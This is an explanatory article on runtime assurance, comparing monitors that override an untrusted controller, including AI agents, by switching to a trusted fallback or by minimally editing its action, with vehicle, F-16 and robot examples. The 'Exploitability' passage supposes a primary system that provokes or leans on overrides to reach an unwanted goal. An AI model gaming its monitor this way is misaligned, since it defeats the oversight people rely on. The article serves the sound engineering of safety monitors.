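# Minimal edits or a trusted fallback: how a monitor should override an untrusted AI's actions

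## What a monitor can do when it rejects an action

Runtime assurance means checking a system's actions while it operates and overriding them when necessary. Engineers use it on aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots whose main controller is too complex, or changes too often, to verify in advance. It divides control between a primary system and a monitor. The primary system is capable but untrusted, and may be a neural network, a language model, complex control software or sometimes a human pilot. It proposes an action, and the monitor checks that action against the current state and approves or rejects it. The resulting action goes to the plant, the control engineer's term for the system being controlled, such as an aircraft or a robot arm.

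When a monitor rejects an action, something still has to happen, because a system such as an aircraft in flight cannot stop while its software computes another action. An override is any case in which the plant (the system being controlled) receives something other than the proposed action. Two kinds are most common in the literature. The monitor can hand control to a fallback, which is a simpler system that engineers already trust, or make a minimal edit, which means executing the acceptable action closest to the proposed one.

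Either arrangement is attractive because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the override, not on the primary system. In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the primary system. That matters a good deal for learned components, which developers retrain constantly. But the safety argument is not automatically independent of the primary system. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), nobody had stated precisely when it is, and one widely used way of certifying such systems breaks that independence.

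### Two overrides in practice

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their recurring example of a fallback. The pilot was the primary system, and the fallback was one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, that did not depend on the pilot's stick inputs.

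The Robotarium, a testbed where researchers remotely run their own programs on a swarm of robots, uses minimal edits. When a program issues an unsafe command, the robots receive the closest safe command instead.

Software has counterparts to both fallbacks and minimal edits. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that reads equipment alerts and maintenance logs and can propose commands to the equipment. When checks fail or uncertainty is high, a supervisor component imposes a conservative fallback that restricts the agent to watching or to reducing the equipment's output, or requires it to escalate the case. For edits, *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes a filter that sits between an AI and its user and modifies the AI's outputs to guarantee safety. A minimal edit might correct the one dangerous step in a chatbot's recipe and leave the rest of the reply unchanged.

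In software, a monitor can also refuse the action and do nothing, an option that moving machines mostly lack. Refusal is the simplest fallback, and a good one wherever doing nothing is safe.

### Unsafe before any rule is broken

Safety rules usually describe states, such as being at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft or not touching a wall. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that satisfy all the rules the constraint set, and they explain why a monitor cannot just check whether the system is in it. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour satisfies the rule because it has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

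The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the safe set, which consists of the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system safe from then on. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a set in which every state obeys the rules and has some control signal that keeps the system inside the set over the whole time horizon. The safe set depends on the machine as well as on the rules, so better brakes enlarge it.

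Engineers often describe the safe set with a barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative inside the set, and use it to limit the permitted actions. Finding a good one is the hard part. For complicated systems, it may be impossible to compute the largest possible safe set, in which case the monitor has to use a smaller one.

A vehicle and a wall are enough to show the check at work. The vehicle is 50 m from the wall and heading straight for it at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The monitor assumes that the brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at that rate takes *v*² / (2 × 5) metres, so the safe set is every state whose distance *d* is at least *v*²/10, and a suitable barrier function is

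*h* = *d* − *v*²/10.

At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 m to stop. It has 50, so *h* = 10 and the present state is safe.

Each decision lasts one second, and the primary system proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor can apply an algorithm from Hobbs and colleagues, which predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed action and accepts the action only if that state lies in the safe set. In one second the vehicle would cover 20 + 1 = 21 m and reach 22 m/s. That would leave 29 m, but stopping from 22 m/s takes 22²/10 = 48.4 m. The barrier function would fall from 10 to −19.4, so the monitor rejects the proposal.

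If it had not, the vehicle would still have been 29 m from the wall at the end of that second and would have broken no rule. Even with full braking from then on, it would have hit the wall about 1.6 seconds later at roughly 14 m/s.

Dropping the proposal and holding the speed steady is also not enough, because that leaves 30 m and the vehicle needs 40 m. Refusing an action is useful in software, but here the override has to brake. A fallback brakes at the monitor's assumed braking limit, while a minimal edit brakes only as hard as the safe set requires.

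### One monitor, either override

Everything in the example up to the rejection is the same for both designs. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit for reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and reward. They define a single safety function φ(*s*, *a*), which equals 1 if the monitor has verified action *a* as safe in state *s* and 0 otherwise. When φ is 1, the proposed action goes ahead under either design. When φ is 0, the designs part:

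- With a fallback, the plant receives ψ(*s*), where ψ is a rule that picks a verified action from the state alone.
- With a minimal edit, the plant receives the action *â* that minimises the distance between *a* and *â*, subject to φ(*s*, *â*) = 1.

The original proposal *a* appears only in the edit's formula, so a rejected proposal still affects the result of a minimal edit but has no effect on what a fallback does. Much of the later disagreement about the two designs stems from this difference.

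The formula for the edit also requires a measure of distance between actions. Distance is easy to define for accelerations, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that defining it may be impossible when the actions are a list of separate options. It is also not obvious how to measure the distance between two chatbot replies.

Some agent software already separates the verdict on an action from the response to it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which several monitors produce a combined verdict on a language model's proposed call, and a separate component then chooses the response using a policy the operator can configure.

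However, a switching design and an editing design can share a monitor only if the fallback can keep the system inside the safe set that the monitor uses. Hobbs and colleagues define the safe set for a switching design by what its particular fallback can achieve, and the set for an editing design by what any available action can achieve. In the vehicle example the two sets are the same, because no available action is safer than braking at the full 5 m/s². A fallback that braked at only 3 m/s² would need more room, so the monitor would have to step in sooner. Editing filters built on barrier functions also commonly use a stricter test than the one-step check, which starts to restrict the primary system before it reaches the boundary. A published comparison of a fallback with an edit may therefore also be a comparison of two monitors, so it is worth checking whether the monitors differ before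 attributing the result to the override.

### The same two designs under other names

Different fields invented these designs more or less separately, so each design has several names, which Hobbs and colleagues discuss in a sidebar to their tutorial. They call the fallback design the Simplex architecture, a name from industrial computing in the 1990s, and the editing design active set invariance filtering. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use the plainer terms "switching-based" and "optimization-based". A review of self-driving vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), uses another pair of terms.

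| Source and field | Fallback | Minimal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, aerospace | Simplex architecture | Active set invariance filter |
| Dunlap and colleagues, spacecraft | Switching-based filter | Optimisation-based filter |
| Krasowski and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Action replacement | Action projection |
| *Contingency Planning*, self-driving vehicles | Switching filter | Minimally invasive filter |

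The match is not perfect. Action replacement is broader than the fallback design, because the replacement may come from a failsafe controller or be drawn at random from the verified actions, and a random draw is not a trusted system. "Safety filter" and "shield" can mean either design. The fallback is also called a backup controller, recovery controller or reversionary controller. A recovery controller gets the system out of danger and hands control back as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller takes over and finishes the job, probably less well.

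### What to measure

**Conservatism** covers two separate faults, overriding harmless actions and changing more than safety requires. The usual terms blur them. Wang and colleagues call switching the least restrictive method in principle, which refers to when the override begins, and call the closest-action correction "minimally invasive", which refers to how large the override is. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly propose several measures: the time spent under override, the size of the change to the command, how near the system is to danger when the override starts, and the volume of the safe set, since a larger set leaves the primary system more room.

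Some conservatism comes from the monitor. It can verify only a subset of the actions that are safe, as Krasowski and colleagues note, so it will reject some safe ones. It can also use the wrong test for safety. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes filters that judge safety by whether one particular backup manoeuvre remains possible, and that therefore alter the proposed control even when the system is operating safely.

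How much conservatism people will tolerate depends on the application. The builders of Auto GCAS ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". This ranking makes sense if, as a pilot in a study of the system said, a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. People tolerate much more conservatism in lift doors, where a false alarm barely inconveniences a passenger.

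For monitors that judge plans or text, the natural measures are the false-rejection rate and the false-acceptance rate, and neither means much alone. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged plans for stacking blocks. It rarely blocked valid plans, wrongly rejecting only 1 of 55, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

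**Exploitability** is how far the primary system can gain from the way the monitor overrides it. Hobbs and colleagues don't list it among their measures, probably because their guarantee holds whatever the primary system proposes. If the model is right, even a hostile primary system cannot push the plant out of the safe set, but it may still use the overrides to achieve an unwanted goal. A primary system rewarded for holding up traffic could propose reckless acceleration to trigger a fallback's hard braking, and one rewarded for haste could rely on minimal edits to turn its proposals into the fastest permitted approach to the wall. One way to measure exploitability is to train or instruct a primary system to pursue such a goal, and to compare its success with and without taking the override rule into account.

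Exploitability differs from dependence, in which an AI learns to rely on the monitor to make its actions safe. An AI can become dependent without having a hostile goal, and a log of executed actions does not show the dependence. Samani and Atkeson recommend recording each of a language model's commands before any filter acts on it. Without that record, neither exploitability nor dependence can be detected.

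**Reliance on a model** is how much safety depends on the monitor's predictions being correct. The vehicle's safe set is calculated using a figure of 5 m/s², so the set is wrong if the road is wet. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system differs significantly from that model. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, though it can be cruder than reality if it errs on the side of caution. Knowing the system's current state matters as much as modeling its physics. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the things a filter needs for its mathematics to be useful.

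To measure this reliance on the model, an engineer can keep the monitor fixed and gradually degrade the plant, with weaker brakes, later sensor readings or a slipperier road, and record how large the model error is at the first violation and how bad that violation is. The engineer also has to record how conservative the monitor is, because a wider safety margin tolerates more error but leads to more overrides when the model is accurate.

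## How switching to a trusted fallback works

A monitor that switches is built around its fallback, because what the fallback can do decides how much freedom the primary system gets. Engineers complete the first two steps before the system runs, and the monitor repeats the rest at every decision:

1. Choose the fallback.
2. Establish the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe.
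3. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to, and test whether it lies in that set.
4. If it does, execute the proposal. If it does not, execute the fallback's action.
5. Hand control back to the primary system once a release condition holds.

Write *s* for the present state, *a* for the proposed action, ψ(*s*) for the fallback's action and *S* for the set from step 2. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the state that the monitor's model predicts one step ahead. The executed action *u* is then

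*u* = *a* if *F*(*s*, *a*) is in *S*, and *u* = ψ(*s*) otherwise.

This rule keeps the system in *S* as long as the system starts there and *F* predicts correctly. Suppose the system is in *S* now. If the monitor accepts the proposal, the next state is in *S*, because the monitor accepts only proposals that *F* predicts will lead there. If the monitor rejects it, the fallback acts, and by definition the fallback keeps the system in *S* from any state in *S*. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and it doesn't depend on how the primary system chose *a*.

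This is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s. A controller simple enough to verify limits the damage that a complicated one can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) cites Lui Sha's 2001 article on the architecture, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex is also the design furthest along towards certification. The standards body ASTM based its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on it, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, only the second edition allowed other kinds of filter.

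### Two ways to test a proposal

In step 3, the monitor must tell whether a predicted state is in *S*. One way is to write the set down in advance, usually with a barrier function *h*. At run time the monitor only has to evaluate *h* once, which takes little computation. Computing the set beforehand takes much more, and the methods for doing so scale poorly to systems with many variables.

Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback while the system operates. It starts from the predicted state and computes where the fallback would take the system over the next *N* steps. It accepts the proposal if every simulated state obeys the safety rules and the last one lies in a backup set, a small set of states in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. Without the backup set, the simulation would show only that the system obeys the rules for those *N* steps. For a car, the backup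 set can be the states in which it is stopped somewhere safe. An aeroplane cannot stop, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly in clear air. A spacecraft can use orbits that stay clear of its neighbour without any thrust.

Simulation suits complicated systems and changing surroundings because engineers can update the model's parameters instead of recomputing a whole set. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated trajectory gets longer, and that a simulation checked only at sampled moments can miss a violation between them. A larger backup set helps because the fallback reaches it sooner, so the simulation can be shorter.

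The choice of test also affects what "trusted" means. With a set written down in advance, engineers have to verify the fallback itself. With simulation, they can verify each trajectory before relying on it. If the fallback fails to find a new safe trajectory, the system follows the last one that passed, all the way to the backup set. Even a neural network can act as the fallback, because engineers have to trust the checker and the model, not the network's ability to succeed every time.

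### The fallback's answer to the vehicle example

The vehicle is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its fallback is full braking at 5 m/s². The written-down set has already ruled out the proposal to accelerate, and a simulation gives the same result. Accelerating is predicted to put the vehicle 29 m from the wall at 22 m/s. One second of full braking then leaves it 9.5 m away at 17 m/s, and it hits the wall during the next second.

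So the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes. After one second, the vehicle has slowed to 15 m/s and covered 17.5 m. It needs another 22.5 m to stop and has 32.5 m left.

The spare distance is still 10 m, because full braking shortens the stopping distance as fast as it uses up the road. Safety did not require the fallback to keep all of that spare distance. A request to hold the speed steady also fails the test, so it would have led to the same full braking.

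### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, uses the simulation test. Its computer projects the path the jet would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up, and compares that path with a terrain profile from an onboard digital map, plus a buffer. The recovery begins when the projected path meets the buffered terrain. A pilot can therefore dive steeply at the ground without interference, as long as the pull-up would still clear it. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro writes that the system prompts the pilot to evade, takes over if the pilot does nothing, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe trajectory.

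The designers chose a fixed manoeuvre, rather than having the computer work out the best escape for each situation, because engineers can verify it beforehand and it needs little computing power. Hobbs and colleagues say pilots trusted the manoeuvre partly because they recognised it from their own training. The related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres. When several are available, a popular approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it, which keeps interference low.

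The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, it stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when the angle of attack is too high, when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and when the jet is flying too slowly for the pull-up, in which case it only notifies the pilot. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and pilots can turn it off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying. The designers thus accepted that the system would not prevent some crashes.

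Shapiro reports that the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure by the time development testing ended in 2010. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, says it entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Before the F-35 version went to the fleet, its test director again said the first objective was to do no harm. The testers checked for nuisance activations, among other things, according to the laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*.

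The Air Force Research Laboratory's most recent count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli arm repeated those figures in December 2026, with an "at least" before the 13, when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These counts cover only rescues, not how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily, which is the subject of the second requirement.

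### Chattering

Suppose the primary system in the vehicle example keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², second after second, and the monitor returns control whenever a proposal passes the test. The vehicle then behaves like this:

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | If it accelerated: distance left / needed to stop (m) | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 29 / 48.4 | Brake |
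| 1 | 32.5 | 15 | 16.5 / 28.9 | Brake |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 9 / 14.4 | Brake |
| 3 | 12.5 | 5 | 6.5 / 4.9 | Accelerate |
| 4 | 6.5 | 7 | Hits the wall | Brake |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Hits the wall | Brake |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | Accelerate |
| 7 | 0.6 | 2 | Hits the wall | Brake |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | Hits the wall | Stay at rest |

The system stays safe throughout, but the fallback takes over three times in eight seconds. This rapid switching back and forth between the primary system and the fallback is called chattering. It happens because the fallback moves the system just far enough for the next proposal to pass, and the primary system then drives it straight back to the boundary. Besides alarming passengers, the abrupt changes can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board. Many real monitors decide far more often than once a second, and the one Jäger and colleagues built decides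 20 times a second.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. If the monitor returns control only when the proposal would leave at least 5 m more than the stopping distance, the fallback brakes continuously for four seconds and stops the vehicle 10 m from the wall. The primary system then accelerates for two seconds before the fallback takes over again, and the vehicle finally stops 4.4 m from the wall. The fallback takes over twice instead of three times, but the vehicle ends up about 4 m farther from the wall than it would without hysteresis.

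A minimum dwell time can prevent chattering by keeping whichever controller takes over in control for a set period, long enough for the disturbance to die down. A latch can also prevent chattering, by keeping the fallback in control until a stated condition is met.

It is less clear how much hysteresis matters in practice. Jäger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated delivery robot that had to follow a path. The monitor returned control to the primary system only once the robot was well inside a core region where the fallback reliably brings it to the path. They compared two degrees of hysteresis with none and found no systematic difference in how far the robot strayed. But distance from the path is an indirect measure of chattering, and they did not report the number of switches for each setting. They list whether hysteresis is needed as an open question.

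Papers differ on which design they associate with chattering. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a weakness of switching that smooth minimal edits eliminate. Jäger and colleagues list it as a reason to avoid edits based on barrier functions, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. These claims are compatible, because an edit that varies smoothly with the state can still jitter if the state measurement is noisy.

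### A fallback certified for too few states

The primary system can enter only states from which the fallback could recover. At 20 m/s, a fallback that brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² needs almost 27 m more to stop, so the monitor has to switch that much earlier. The monitor can also switch earlier than necessary, because it has to treat a state as unsafe if nobody has certified that the fallback can recover from it, even when it would.

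Jäger and colleagues addressed both causes in October 2026. Their robot has to stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback is a simple rule that steers toward a point ahead on the path. What it can recover from depends on how sharply the path bends.

Certification has two stages, both completed before the robot moves. The first finds the core region, an ellipse of small position and heading errors from which the fallback provably converges on the path, however the path bends within the permitted range. The ellipse is easy to check but leaves out many recoverable states. The second stage therefore divides the remaining states into cells and, for each narrow range of curvature, computes bounds on every trajectory that could start in a cell. If the bounds show that every trajectory stays within 1 m of the path and reaches the ellipse, the cell counts as safe. Otherwise, the program splits the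 cell and tries again. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

At run time, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the cells certified for that curvature. On a gentle bend, the primary system no longer has to obey limits needed only on sharp ones. Each decision is a lookup, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available.

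The monitor can also use several fallbacks. It accepts a proposal if at least one of them could recover from the predicted state, and it records which one. If none could recover from the state predicted for a later proposal, the recorded fallback takes over, because it can still handle the robot's current state. Once the robot is closer to the path, a faster fallback may replace the first. Jäger and colleagues used two fallbacks, one driving at 1 m/s and certified for 752 cells, and the other driving at 1.5 m/s and certified for 664.

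They compared the arrangements in 1,000 simulated runs each, reversing the primary system's steering for three seconds and recording how far off the path the robot was when the fallback took over. A larger distance means the monitor waited longer before switching. The average was 0.392 m with only the fast fallback and 0.439 m with both fallbacks, so having both gave the primary system slightly more freedom, just under 5 cm. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path in either case.

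Combining the fallbacks worked less well in tests on a physical robot. The monitor had to predict more than one step ahead because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. When it looked half a second ahead, each fallback on its own kept the robot within the 1 m limit in all of its interventions, 86 in total. With both available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, and Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to switches made directly to the faster fallback. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead eliminated the violations, but a longer prediction also makes the monitor switch sooner, which reduces the freedom the second fallback was meant to provide. They did not record how far off the path the robot was at each takeover in the physical tests, so it is unknown whether any of the 5 cm gain remained.

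In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot along an urban route. The fallbacks took over about once per run, for no more than roughly a second. This suggests that such a monitor can let a competent primary system run with little interruption, although the test had only three runs and no comparison run with only one fallback.

### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. To make things safer after the collision, its software then began to pull the car over out of traffic, dragging the woman, who was underneath, about 6 m. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy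 Exponent. They found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

With a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still, although pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact. Cruise's software was not a textbook Simplex monitor, but the accident exposes a gap in the switching rule. The rule never tests the fallback's own action, relying instead on the system already being in *S*, where the fallback is safe by definition. After a collision the system is no longer in *S*, so the fallback is no longer guaranteed to be safe. A designer therefore has to decide separately what the system should do once something has gone wrong, and how it will recognise that.

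A faulty sensor can also make a fallback harmful. If an F-16's navigation unit failed and reported the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe additional monitors alongside the one that checks for danger. A failure monitor looks for stale or implausible data and stops the fallback from acting on it. An interlock monitor blocks a manoeuvre that would otherwise be safe but is unsafe in the circumstances. For example, if two robots are attached, a sudden movement by one could damage both.

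Fallbacks that guard against different dangers can conflict. An aircraft might have one fallback for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace, and both dangers can arise at once. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying into the forbidden zone. A single system that weighs both dangers together could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify one at a time, but much of the proof that the aircraft is safe then depends on the component that chooses between them.

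## How editing an action as little as possible works

A switching monitor needs one safe way out that engineers have prepared in advance. An editing monitor needs a description of every action that is acceptable at the moment, and it picks the one closest to the proposal. With *a* for the proposed action, *F* for the model's one-step prediction and *S* for the safe set, as before, the executed action *u* is the solution of an optimisation problem:

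minimise ‖*u* − *a*‖² over the available actions, subject to *F*(*s*, *u*) being in *S*.

A monitor can make minimal edits without a fallback. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) describes a software library that supports both minimal edits and switching to a fallback. The user has to supply a fallback only for switching, or for edits whose constraints come from a simulated fallback trajectory.

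### The edit's answer to the vehicle example

The vehicle is again 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the proposal is +2 m/s². If the monitor executes an acceleration *u* for one second instead, the speed becomes 20 + *u* and the distance becomes 30 − *u*/2. That state is in the safe set if

30 − *u*/2 ≥ (20 + *u*)²/10, which rearranges to *u*² + 45*u* + 100 ≤ 0.

The inequality holds for *u* between −42.66 and −2.34. The brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², so the acceptable actions range from −5 to −2.34, and the one closest to +2 is −2.34. The monitor therefore brakes at about 2.34 m/s². After one second the vehicle is moving at 17.66 m/s and is 31.17 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop.

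The fallback's full braking left 10 m to spare. The edited action uses up all of that margin in the first second, which puts the vehicle at the edge of the safe set, where full braking is the only acceptable action. If the primary system keeps proposing to accelerate, the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² for another 3.5 seconds and comes to rest touching the wall. The optimisation minimises only the change to the present decision, so a small change now can force a large one a moment later.

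### The barrier condition

Most editing filters don't solve the one-step problem directly, because for a complicated machine the set of acceptable actions can have an awkward shape. They put a condition on how fast the barrier function *h* changes. Write *ḣ* for its rate of change. The system can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where *h* = 0, so it stays inside if *h* is never falling there:

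*ḣ* ≥ 0 wherever *h* = 0.

This is Nagumo's condition, which dates from 1942. Ravaioli and colleagues point out that it is impractical on its own, because the boundary has no volume. A filter that acted only there would do nothing until the last instant, and a computer that samples the state at intervals would usually miss that instant. Requiring *ḣ* ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, since the vehicle could then never use any of its spare distance. The usual solution is to add a term that relaxes the condition away from the boundary:

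*ḣ* ≥ −*αh*, where *α* is a positive number.

At the boundary, the new term is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Further inside, *h* may fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. With *α* = 1 per second, *h* can lose at most 63% of its value in any second and never reaches zero. More generally, *αh* can be replaced by any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero.

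In the vehicle example *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/5, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ −5 + 5*αh*/*v*.

With no spare distance, the vehicle must brake fully. With 10 m to spare at 20 m/s, the answer depends on *α*:

| *α* (per second) | Upper limit on *u* (m/s²) | Action executed | Spare distance if held for one second (m) |
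|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.75 | Brake at 3.75 | 5.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | Brake at 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | Hold speed | −10 |
| 3 | +2.5 | Accelerate at 2, as proposed | −19.4 |

The last two rows are unsafe because the condition assumes the monitor corrects the action continuously, but this monitor decides only once a second. A slow monitor needs a small *α* or an added margin. A small *α* also makes the filter more conservative. At 20 m/s, a filter with *α* = 1 overrides the proposed acceleration whenever the spare distance is below 28 m, and one with *α* = 0.5 does so below 56 m. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes larger values as less restrictive but more myopic.

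The condition can limit *u* only because *u* appears in *ḣ*. Had the designer simply used the distance to the wall as the barrier function, *h* = *d*, then *ḣ* would be −*v*, which the monitor cannot change instantly. The standard remedy is a high-order barrier function, which applies the same step twice. Define *g* = *ḣ* + *α*₁*h* and require *ġ* ≥ −*α*₂*g*. For the vehicle this gives

*u* ≤ −(*α*₁ + *α*₂)*v* + *α*₁*α*₂*d*.

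With both constants at 1, a vehicle 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can do. The construction doesn't account for this limit, so a designer has to check separately that the vehicle can brake as hard as required.

A barrier function based on stopping distance includes the braking limit. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) uses one of the same form as the vehicle's to keep inspection craft from hitting the spacecraft they inspect. Its braking limit is the acceleration the thrusters can produce minus the worst-case acceleration that orbital motion could add.

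### From one constraint to several

For many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force or torque does. The barrier condition then has the form *p*·*u* ≥ *q*, where *p* and *q* depend on the present state. Its boundary in the space of actions is flat, and the closest acceptable action lies straight across from the proposal. If *p*·*a* ≥ *q*, the answer is *a*. Otherwise it is

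*u* = *a* + (*q* − *p*·*a*) *p* / ‖*p*‖².

The bracket is how far the proposal falls short, and *p* gives the direction that reduces the shortfall fastest. For the vehicle with *α* = 1, *p* is −4 and *q* is 10. The proposal of +2 gives −4 × 2 = −8, which is 18 short of 10, so the formula changes the proposal by 18 × (−4)/16 = −4.5 and returns −2.5, as in the table.

Applying this formula to several constraints in turn can fail. Suppose a robot proposes to move east at 2 m/s and north at 2 m/s. One constraint limits its eastward speed to 1 m/s. The robot is also touching a wall that runs north-east, so it must not move north faster than it moves east. Correcting the eastward speed gives 1 m/s east and 2 m/s north, which would drive the robot into the wall. Correcting for the wall then gives 1.5 m/s east and 1.5 m/s north, which breaks the speed limit again. The closest action that satisfies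 both constraints is 1 m/s east and 1 m/s north, and finding it requires considering them together.

Finding the acceptable action closest to the one the AI proposed means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints, which is a quadratic program. If any acceptable action exists, this program has exactly one solution, and standard software finds it quickly.

### What "smallest" hides

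The closest action depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose a car is about to clip an obstacle and can avoid it by braking, steering or both. The proposal is to do neither, and the constraint is

braking in m/s² + 0.5 × steering in degrees ≥ 4.

The formula returns braking at 3.2 m/s² and steering by 1.6 degrees. If the designer records the steering angle in radians instead of degrees, the formula returns braking at 0.005 m/s² and steering by 8 degrees for the same car and constraint. One radian is about 57 degrees, so the same turn is a much smaller number in radians and counts as a much smaller change in the optimisation.

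Designers can make the choice explicit by weighting the distance. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it with a matrix *G*, which can vary with the state, so that steering could cost more at high speed than in a car park. The closed-form answer becomes

*u* = *a* + (*q* − *p*·*a*) *G*⁻¹*p* / (*p*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*p*).

With a single control input, such as the vehicle's acceleration, *G* cancels out. With two or more, *G* determines how much the edit changes each input, and the safety requirement doesn't specify what *G* should be.

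A small change to an action can also change the system's behaviour a lot. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a filter that kept an aircraft's pitch rate within limits and still let the aircraft reach its target state. While active, however, the filter significantly altered how the controlled aircraft responded, and the original controller's robustness margins (how much error it could tolerate before becoming unstable) were no longer guaranteed.

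There is no agreed way to measure how close two actions are when they consist of code, text or tool calls. Counting characters would treat the commands "rm -r ./tmp" and "rm -r /tmp" as nearly identical, although the first deletes a project folder and the second deletes a directory that the whole machine shares. Suppose an agent proposes to pay $10,000 to an unapproved account. The closest permitted call might pay the same sum to an approved account, pay a permitted $50 to the original account, or save the payment as a draft for a person to approve. The first option changes only one field of the call, but it sends $10,000 to someone nobody meant to pay.

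### Constraints that cannot all be met

The optimisation has no solution if no action satisfies every constraint. For example, a vehicle might have to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid a wall, and at 3 m/s² or less to avoid being hit by the lorry behind.

One remedy is to decide beforehand which constraint may be violated. McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) did this for a small inspection satellite in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*. The satellite had to keep its sensor pointed away from the Sun, its battery charged, its temperature down and its antenna towards a ground station, among other things. They added a slack variable to the antenna constraint, which lets the optimisation violate that constraint at a penalty. The penalty weight is so large (for example, 10¹²) that the violation happens only when there would otherwise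 be no solution. At least one constraint must have no slack.

Of 5,000 simulations started from random states that satisfied all the constraints, 98.32% finished without a violation, not counting the antenna. The other 84 failed even though the simulation had no sensor noise or outside disturbances. Failures were more common when two of the satellite's reaction wheels started near their speed limits.

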